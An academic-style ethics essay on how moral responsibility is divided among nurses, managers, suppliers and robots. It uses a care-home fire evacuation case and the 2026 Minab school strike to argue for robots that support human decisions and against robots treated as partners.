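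But nobody asks a police dog to decide whether a suspect deserves prison. It is fairly clear what counts as success in the tasks we give animals, but not in moving the woman above the kitchen. The comparison therefore fits much better if the robot drops her on the stairs than if it carries her down safely against her wishes. Köhler could answer that a careful user does not give an instrument a job it is unfit for, so a manager who leaves this decision to a robot may already have failed in his duty. That is a good answer if no robot is fit to make the decision. If some robot might be, we need to know what would make it fit, and we cannot learn that from the comparison with dogs.

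### The manager who picked the robot

The manager who gave the robot sole control of evacuations was not counterfactually responsible for its harmful move, but on Köhler's account he can still be responsible, because he put the robot to work and so had a user's duties. If he knew that the robot made harmful moves more often than the nurse, he took a risk he should not have taken. If he had checked that it made them less often, the death was an accident.

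Nyholm's account is harder to apply here, because nobody supervises the robot during the fire. The manager can withdraw it later and the supplier can update it, but neither is supervision, just as a parent who inspects the garden a week later did not supervise the raking. Nyholm could still appeal to this kind of control, since he counts it when he discusses military robots. But the manager is responsible for this death because of a decision he made before it, whatever he can do afterwards.

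If the manager had picked the nurse, he would not have been using her as an instrument in Köhler's sense, because she can answer for her own decisions. He therefore has more to answer for if he picks the robot, even when the robot is safer. That seems correct, but it gives a nervous manager a reason to pick the nurse to protect himself rather than the residents.

### One robot with several users

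Nyholm admits that his account does not settle what to say about a privately owned car that its maker monitors. The traveller decides where to go, and the company decides how the car gets there, so the car serves both of them. He offers questions instead of a verdict:

- Who is supervising the car?
- Who can start it, stop it or take over?
- Whose preferences does its driving style follow?
- Who is best placed to observe what it does on the road?
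- Who understands, at least in outline, how it works?

Nyholm adds that ownership and people's roles also matter. Köhler remarks that people would ask the same questions about any instrument that had gone wrong. In the care home, the answers point to different parties. The nurse can start the robot and see what it does, the home owns it, and the supplier understands it and chose how it climbs stairs. Nyholm does not say which answer should count most.

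Köhler's list of duties is more helpful because each of these people can fail in a duty of their own, but it helps less when users get in one another's way. Suppose nurses on two floors summon the robot at the same moment. It goes to the lower floor, and a man on the upper floor dies. Both nurses used the robot for a proper purpose, and neither meant to keep him waiting. Police dog handlers rarely face this problem, because a dog usually works with one handler at a time. The responsibility seems to lie with whoever let two people summon one robot without settling which call should come first.

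That may have been the manager and the supplier's engineers, who planned the installation together. They can meet all of Bratman's conditions and make the commitments to one another that Gilbert describes. Theories of joint action may therefore help to divide responsibility among the people behind a robot, even if the robot does not act jointly with them.

### Robots that negotiate

Köhler wrote about machines that only perform a service, and he allows in a footnote that some machine might meet Bratman's conditions. Suppose the robot proposes taking the woman down the back stairs while the nurse holds the fire door. The nurse objects that the light there is broken. The robot then proposes the front stairs, provided the nurse moves a wheelchair out of the way, and she agrees. Software that revises a plan when a user objects is now common, so this example is plausible.

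Whether the nurse and the robot share an intention depends on what intentions are. Nyholm and Köhler both characterise agents by how they function. On this view, the robot may well intend that the two of them get the woman out, and its plan clearly meshes with the nurse's. Miller disagrees. When two robots lift a piano onto a truck, adjusting to each other as they go, he calls this a "joint doing" rather than a joint action, because the robots have functions that people gave them but no ends of their own. Strasser (2023) and her co-author look for a position in between. They argue that some interactions with machines are more than tool use, but that describing the machine as having intentions makes it too easy to treat it as a full moral agent.

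We can decide who is responsible without settling whether a robot is a partner or an instrument. If an adult and a ten-year-old negotiated a plan for a robbery, we would still hold the adult responsible. Similarly, if a robot and a nurse carry out an evacuation together, that does not make the robot capable of deserving blame for it. Better reasoning would not be enough either. As *Robots and AI are not one moral category* (2026) points out, a robot can deliberate well while incentives, training and pressure from users still spread control over its behaviour.

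Cañas goes further than Nyholm and says that some intelligent machines are no longer tools but collaborators. He thinks that people who work together share responsibility because each supervises the other, and he would extend this principle to machines. A robot that checks whether the nurse has locked the wheels of a bed is supervising her in his sense, so it would share responsibility for an accident involving the bed. But the robot cannot compensate the daughter, lose its job or regret anything. Cañas is more persuasive about harms that arise when both parties did their own part properly. For example, the nurse might take a pause in the lift to mean that the robot had finished, and let go of the rail. In such cases he blames the design of the interaction, and people are responsible for that design.

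Negotiation does affect how much blame the nurse deserves. If the robot reports that the resident has no refusal on file, and the nurse has good reason to rely on that report, she has an excuse for moving the resident that she would not have had with a hoist, which gives her no such information. The supplier then bears more responsibility, because it sold a machine whose reports the staff would reasonably believe.

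### Gunkel's objection

In *Mind the gap*, Gunkel (2017) doubts that a theory which works for corkscrews and telephones will work for every robot. He borrows Marx's idea that a machine replaces the worker who held the tool, not the tool itself. A self-driving car replaces the driver. In 2016 the American road safety regulator told Google that it would interpret "driver" in its rules as the car's driving system, since nobody inside would be able to drive. Like Matthias, Gunkel points to machines that learn, and he adds that people do not treat social robots as mere things. American soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan gave their robots names and promotions, and risked their lives to protect them.

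Gunkel claims that "instrument" no longer describes robots adequately, though he does not conclude that they are responsible for what they do. He is right if an instrument is something like a hammer. But a guard dog also replaces a night watchman, learns from experience and wins its owner's affection, and its owner still has to answer for it. Something with all these features can still be an instrument in Köhler's sense.

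Another reply comes from Miller's account of roles, on which a robot can take over some of a nurse's tasks but not her duties, because it cannot recognise a duty or act for the sake of one. Those duties remain with people, who must make sure that somebody fulfils them. The regulator's letter is compatible with this, because it settled how to read a definition and did not give the software money to compensate a pedestrian.

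Gunkel's example of a learning machine is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Within a day, users had taught it to post bigoted messages. Microsoft first blamed those users and then apologised, but Gunkel complains that it accepted responsibility only for failing to anticipate what happened. On Köhler's account, Microsoft was right to accept responsibility for that failure, and the failure was serious, just as a breeder would be at fault for letting strangers train her dogs to bite even if she never taught them to herself.

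He also fears holding developers responsible for unintended results would make them too cautious, though he concedes that this might resemble the testing we require of new medicines. Such caution seems welcome when the machine carries frail people downstairs.

His objection is stronger against a careless use of the word "instrument". He quotes the adage "It's a poor carpenter who blames his tools." A carpenter usually chooses his own chisel and can see when it is blunt, but the nurse did not choose the robot and cannot inspect what it has learned. Applying the adage to her would make her a moral crumple zone. Köhler avoids this by giving the supplier duties of its own, but a lawyer or a newspaper that called the robot "just a tool" might not.

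Calling the robot a partner also carries a risk. Discussing theories that spread responsibility over a network of people and machines, Gunkel describes how members can pass the blame to one another. Low-ranking defendants at Nuremberg said that they were following orders, and senior American officials blamed a few soldiers for the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib. A care home that counted its robot as a member of the team could also blame the robot, which would not dispute it.

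## The case for robots as tools that support human decisions

The home could rule out that excuse by leaving the decision to a person and using the robot only to inform her and carry out her orders. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. Some decisions need an answerable person, someone who weighed the reasons and can explain and defend the choice.
2. Robots cannot be answerable.
3. Replacing the person with a robot, or presenting the robot as her partner, weakens accountability.
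4. A robot that only supports her decision preserves accountability.

If all four are true, robots should support human judgement in these decisions, not replace it. Strictly, the conclusion also requires accountability to be worth the loss of speed and accuracy, and some of the best objections concern that loss.

### The advocates and their reasons

In September 2010 two British research councils held a meeting on robots in everyday life, with specialists from technology, industry, law, the arts and social science. The group drew up five rules, which appeared online in 2011 and again in *Principles of robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2017). Isaac Asimov's fictional laws tell robots how to behave, whereas these rules are for the people who design, sell and use them. In shortened form they are:

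- Nobody should design a robot solely or mainly to kill or harm people, except for national security.
- Humans, not robots, are responsible agents, and they should design and operate robots to comply with the law.
- Robots are products, and their makers should ensure that they are safe and secure.
- Robots are manufactured artefacts, and nobody should use an illusion of emotions or intentions to exploit vulnerable users.
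- It should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot.

For the last rule, Boden and colleagues suggest a register like the one for cars. British law required every car to have a registered keeper but did not require dogs to have a registered owner.

Bryson (2016), in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics*, recalls that officials feared the public would reject robots as it had rejected genetically modified food. The academics were more worried about robots' charisma. They had all seen people become confused about what robots are, and thought companies and governments could exploit this confusion by setting robots up as responsible for human lives. Bryson wants robots to be as easy to trace as cars, whose number plates lead to their owners even when no one is in the car.

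These rules support the premise that robots cannot be answerable, but they do not require a person to make each decision. A registered keeper could answer for a robot that decided by itself to evacuate the home, even if he could not explain its decision. The case for support therefore also depends on the claim that some decisions need a person who can give reasons for each one. Boden and colleagues also go too far when they write that if a robot malfunctions and causes damage, "a human will be to blame", since some accidents are nobody's fault.

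Boddington (2016), in *EPSRC principles of robotics*, points out that if humans are responsible under the rules and robots are not, then using robots replaces responsible agents with machines that are not responsible. This is the best support for the claim that replacing people weakens accountability.

Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass (2007) had a more practical objection to robot partners. Nass had helped to show, in the desert-survival experiment, that people can feel like part of a team with a computer. But he and Groom concluded that "robots fail as teammates", because calling a robot a teammate leads people to expect it to fill a human role, and they react badly when it can't. In *What's the Best Role for a Robot?* (2008), Groom explains that teammates share a goal and an understanding of the task, put the group's needs before their own, and trust one another. All of this depends on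 conversation, and she wrote that no robot came close to taking a full part in one. Language models have since removed much of that obstacle, which weakens this argument. Bryson's argument is unaffected, because a robot that talks well still cannot face consequences.

Evans, Robbins and Bryson (2023) argue in *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?* that a machine may choose its means, but at least one human always chooses its ends, and that person's interests may differ from those of the people working beside the machine. Most people's AI "co-workers" will probably belong to their employer. A nurse who thinks of the robot as a colleague may forget that the manager set it to clear the building quickly. "Always" is too strong for a robot that learns, for the same reason that Medsker and Virmani's similar claim was too strong. But the warning about interests holds even if people did not choose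 everything the robot pursues.

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman has done the most to describe robots as tools that support human decisions. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) treats automation and human control as separate scales, so a design can have high levels of both. *Hitting the Books*, an extract from his later book, gives examples. A Mars rover detects and avoids obstacles by itself, while dozens of operators on Earth control its systems. The da Vinci surgical robot makes precise movements inside the body while a surgeon guides its instruments from a console. He also thinks that designers who make machines imitate people waste what machines do well. For example, one team built a rescue robot that sent its operators text descriptions of its video, although the video itself would have given them more information, and faster.

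The da Vinci robot is an easy example because it leaves every cut to the surgeon. The care home's robot is a harder one because it would have to keep a frail woman balanced on the stairs without help, while the nurse still decided whether she used them. The advice arrangement makes this possible, and it would score high on both of Shneiderman's scales.

He objects to the word "teammate" mainly when designers use it, and does not mind users describing their computers that way. He cites Lionel Robert's warning that human-like robots can create false expectations of robot responsibility. Experiments have found only small effects from presenting robots as partners, so this part of the case rests more on such warnings than on measurements.

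### Five design choices

The case becomes more definite when it is turned into instructions for the people who buy and install the robot.

| Design choice | In the care home |
|---|---|
| One named decision-maker | The rota names the nurse who decides on evacuations during each shift |
| Advice that takes effect only through that person's decision | The robot lifts nobody until she orders it to |
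| A machine-like look and a subordinate role | The robot has no face or name, and the staff manual lists it as equipment |
| Records of advice and reasons | The robot stores what it detected and recommended, and she adds why she agreed or disagreed |
| Enough time to disagree | The robot alerts her early enough for her to check the corridor and speak to the resident |

Naming one decision-maker has the strongest support. Naumov and Tao proved that two parties can avoid structural diffusion only if one of them can settle the decision alone. If the robot cannot be held responsible, that party must be the nurse. Research on social loafing gives some reason to expect that she will then decide more carefully, though the proof does not show this.

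The same analysis supports requiring the nurse's order before the robot acts, because if she can only veto its actions, nobody is responsible when the robot never starts. The hospital experiments suggest that this requirement would make little difference to how outsiders judge her. But if smoke overcomes her before she gives the order, residents stay in bed. That may be the wrong default for a resident who has never refused to be moved, so the home needs a second person whom the robot can call.

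The evidence for making robots look like machines is weak. Hinds and colleagues found only a modest effect of appearance and no clear effect of role labels alone. Designers also have limited influence over how people see a robot. *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference* distinguishes the human-like features that designers give a machine from the human qualities that users attribute to it. Groom cites a study of families who owned a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner. Half of them developed a social relationship with it, and some arranged "play dates" with other Roombas. Calling a robot equipment also does not guarantee that people will hold only humans responsible, since Longin and colleagues found that people described a car's AI assistant as a tool and still gave it a share of the responsibility.

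Records help after a failure. Investigators could reconstruct the Tempe crash almost second by second because the car had stored what its software did. The Next Web's *Why we need human-centered AI* (2022) describes Shneiderman's model of a control centre, which keeps an audit trail for the same purpose. It is less certain that records improve a supervisor's decisions, and this depends partly on what they contain. In Communications of the ACM's *Can AI Make the Team?*, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni warns that an AI's explanation may not reflect the process that produced its answer. The robot should therefore store its sensor readings and settings as well as any explanation it generates. The nurse's account may also be unreliable if she writes it the next morning, when she knows how things turned out, so a few words spoken into the handset at the time would be better evidence.

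It hardly takes an experiment to show that a nurse with no time to disagree has no real control. But time alone is not enough, since flawed advice in the Pakistani trial was associated with lower scores even though the physicians had more than 12 minutes for each case.

### A final say that is nominal or harmful

Green and other critics of human oversight would say that the nurse may have the final say only in theory. The Next Web reports a similar complaint, that few users will learn the controls or bother to use them. Shneiderman replies that better interfaces can solve this, and that controls for starting, operating and overriding a machine have made systems safer. This is convincing for a lift or a camera, where users notice at once when something has gone wrong, but less so for a robot whose bad advice looks exactly like its good advice.

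A better reply is that the home can use drills to find out whether the nurses catch the robot's bad recommendations. If they approve 19 out of 20, the robot is deciding almost alone, even if the rota lists a nurse as responsible. The objection then holds against that particular arrangement, and the home must improve it or stop describing the decision as the nurse's.

Even a genuine final say can make decisions worse. Communications of the ACM reports that MIT's Center for Collective Intelligence found that, on average, humans and AI together performed significantly worse than the better of the two alone. This is a demanding comparison, because a nurse with a robot could do better than a nurse without one and still do worse than the robot by itself. But if the robot could work alone, involving the nurse in such a case makes the decisions worse, as happened when Douer and Meyer's weak inspectors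 overruled a machine that could see better than they could.

The reply is that the decision has two parts. How likely the woman is to die on the stairs is a question of fact, and the robot may well estimate it better than the nurse can. But better sensors cannot determine how much the woman's refusal should count. So the robot could display her refusal and the two risks of death from the invented case, 20 per cent if she goes and 30 per cent if she stays, without making a recommendation. The nurse could then rely on the estimates and decide whether lowering the risk by ten percentage points justifies carrying the woman out against her will. If the fire brigade got stuck and the risk of staying rose to 60 per cent, the nurse might reasonably change her mind.

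This design needs testing, since a tired nurse may treat the lower number as a recommendation. It is also no reason to put a person back in charge of tasks where people agree on what counts as success and the machine succeeds far more often. Waymo's record suggests that city driving is becoming such a task.

### Decisions that cannot wait

If a resident starts to slip from the robot's arms on the stairs, the robot has to tighten its grip before anyone could give an order. Shneiderman accepts that some tasks require autonomy because the response must be rapid, and for these he asks for "great care and constant review of performance", as The Next Web quotes him. The case for using robots to support human decisions can easily allow this exception, because nobody needs to weigh reasons before tightening a grip.

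Decisions that are urgent and also require judgement are more difficult. The manager could make part of such a decision in advance, by agreeing with each resident what the robot should do in a fire and signing the instruction. But the robot would then replace any judgement the nurse might have exercised during the fire, so the advocates would get only part of what they wanted.

### Search dogs and other teammates

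Many specialists in human–machine teaming think that people and robots will coordinate badly unless designers treat the robot as a partner. A common example in *Tools or Teammates?* (McCarthy, 2023), an online discussion among such specialists, is the search dog, which lacks human abilities but is still part of a rescue team. Nancy Cooke suggests thinking of machine teammates as members of another species. She defines a team as a group whose members depend on one another and have different roles in pursuing a common goal. Christopher Miller adds that designers should at least allow for the idea of machine teammates because users often treat machines that way.

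The dog is a good model for the advice arrangement. It can find a buried survivor that no human searcher could detect, and bark to alert its handler. The handler and the rescue leader then decide whether to dig there, which may mean leaving another part of the building. Cooke writes that treating a machine as a teammate does not put it in control. The home could therefore accept her view of coordination and still give the nurse sole power to order a move. Much of the remaining disagreement is about the word "teammate", which a manager can use to avoid responsibility.

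However, Michael Rayo argues in the same discussion that "tool" is dangerous too, because it hides how machines affect their users' thinking. A robot that reports "low smoke risk" may stop a nurse from checking the door, whereas a hoist does not change what she notices when she enters a room. Rayo is right, and research on automation bias supports him, so designers who call a robot a tool still have to consider how it influences the person using it.

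In practice, he wants a machine to be observable, predictable and directable. Stephen Gilbert, another participant, wants users to be able to see its plans, assumptions and reasoning. A supplier can provide all of this in a machine that the staff regard as equipment. Such a machine can also support the mutual monitoring that Cañas recommends, since a robot can warn the nurse of a mistake without sharing the blame for it. The discussion offers expert opinion on whether the partner design improves coordination, but an experiment comparing two equally capable robots, one designed as a partner and one as a tool, would test it.

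### Robots that respond to blame

Some philosophers want certain robots to detect and respond to people's social reactions. They argue that people already blame and thank machines, and get frustrated when the machines don't respond. If people get used to machines that don't respond to blame, they may also become less inclined to hold one another responsible, and children may not learn to do so properly. Such a robot might detect that somebody is upset, assess what has gone wrong and offer a remedy, without having to pretend it has emotions.

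The case for support is compatible with most of this. If the daughter shouts at the robot, it could record her complaint and give her the manager's name and telephone number. It should not apologise on the home's behalf, because that might make the matter seem closed before anyone had explained anything to her. Other roboticists go further and defend deception, for example to make lonely people less depressed. Bryson replies that experiments would have to show that deception is necessary. She doubts that it is, because people become attached to fictional characters even though they know the characters aren't real.

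The predicted effect on people's habits is speculative, and the opposite is also possible. In the discussion that McCarthy began, Stephanie Tulk Jesso worries that human-like machines could lead people to treat their human teammates unfairly or rudely. In any case, a robot that keeps a resident company does a different job from one that decides whether to carry her out of a fire. The home could make the companion robot as sociable as its residents like and still design the rescue robot so that it doesn't look like a partner in the decision.

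### The school strike in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two cruise missiles hit a primary school in Minab. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), a United Nations fact-finding mission attributed the strike to the United States, reported 157 deaths, including 123 children, and found reasonable grounds to believe it was a war crime. By late September the American military had not officially accepted responsibility. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that the military's regional commander had testified only that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

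*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that Palantir's Maven Smart System, which assesses intelligence and proposes targets, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That is about one every 86 seconds, but the figure does not show how long anyone spent on each target. With 100 reviewers on duty throughout, each target could have had more than two hours of one person's attention, and staff may have prepared many of them before the war.

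Press reports citing American officials have blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on artificial intelligence. The most detailed account comes from Bloomberg, whose unnamed sources took part in the military's internal review. As EconoTimes summarises it, military records still listed the school as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, Maven included the site among its recommended targets, and some staff trusted the recommendations too much. Work on target lists took minutes, compared with hours in earlier wars. Specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site, and Bloomberg linked this to staff cuts and decisions about the specialists' role.

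Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Retired general David Petraeus believes a human made the final decision. In July, members of Congress demanded that the Pentagon release the findings of its probe into the school strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had not done so by 26 November. It is therefore not established whether Maven played any part in the decision to hit the school.

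Maven advises people and does not fire anything, so the strike bears more on decision support in general than on robots. The missiles hit a school even though people kept the final say, so if Bloomberg's sources are right, support failed in a way that should make advocates of human control uncomfortable. Making such a system look more like a machine would not help, since Maven is software without a face or a body. The missing safeguard would be a person with the time, information and duty to question the recommendation. Faster work on target lists could have freed staff to do that, but only if someone had told them to use the time that way.

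Palantir's statement is compatible with this account, because software can work as designed while people rely on it too heavily. But if Maven did not influence the decision, the strike is not evidence for or against decision support. Even Bloomberg's account cannot show that officers working without Maven would have avoided striking the school, because the same outdated record could have misled them. It also cannot show whether a weapon that chose its own targets would have done better or worse.

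Whatever Maven's role turns out to be, the strike exposes a weakness in the premise that using machines only to support human decisions preserves accountability. Having a human decide makes an explanation possible, but the institution can still withhold it. Pentagon officials stress that human commanders decide on strikes, yet nine months later the Pentagon had published no explanation of who approved this one or why.

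The Yeshiva World, also citing Bloomberg, reports that the military and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven. The software can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in civilian use. This added automation gives people better grounds for disagreeing, the kind of support Shneiderman has in mind. But Maven still cannot correct outdated entries in the military's main databases, so somebody has to be responsible for keeping them up to date.

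### Which decisions, and on what conditions

These objections limit the case to fewer decisions than its advocates often suggest. A robot should support a person's decision rather than replace it when no agreed rule settles the matter, a mistake could do serious and irreversible harm, and there is time for a person to think. One such decision is whether to carry the woman above the kitchen downstairs against her wishes, if the fire is slow enough that the nurse has a few minutes. Another is whether to attack a building that might be a school, if the attack can wait for someone to check. Braking for a pedestrian does not meet these conditions, because it cannot wait and hardly anyone disputes what the car should do. The order of the morning baths does not meet them either, because a nurse can change it the next day.

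Even for the decisions that qualify, the person must be able to do the job. She needs the power to settle the matter, the relevant facts, and some knowledge of what the robot fails to detect. She should also have shown in drills that she catches the robot's bad advice without rejecting much of its good advice. The people affected, or someone acting for them, must be able to obtain her reasons afterwards. A home that cannot meet these conditions should name the manager who chose the arrangement as the decision-maker on the rota, because she would be there only to take the blame. The manager should have to explain why he thought the robot was fit to decide.
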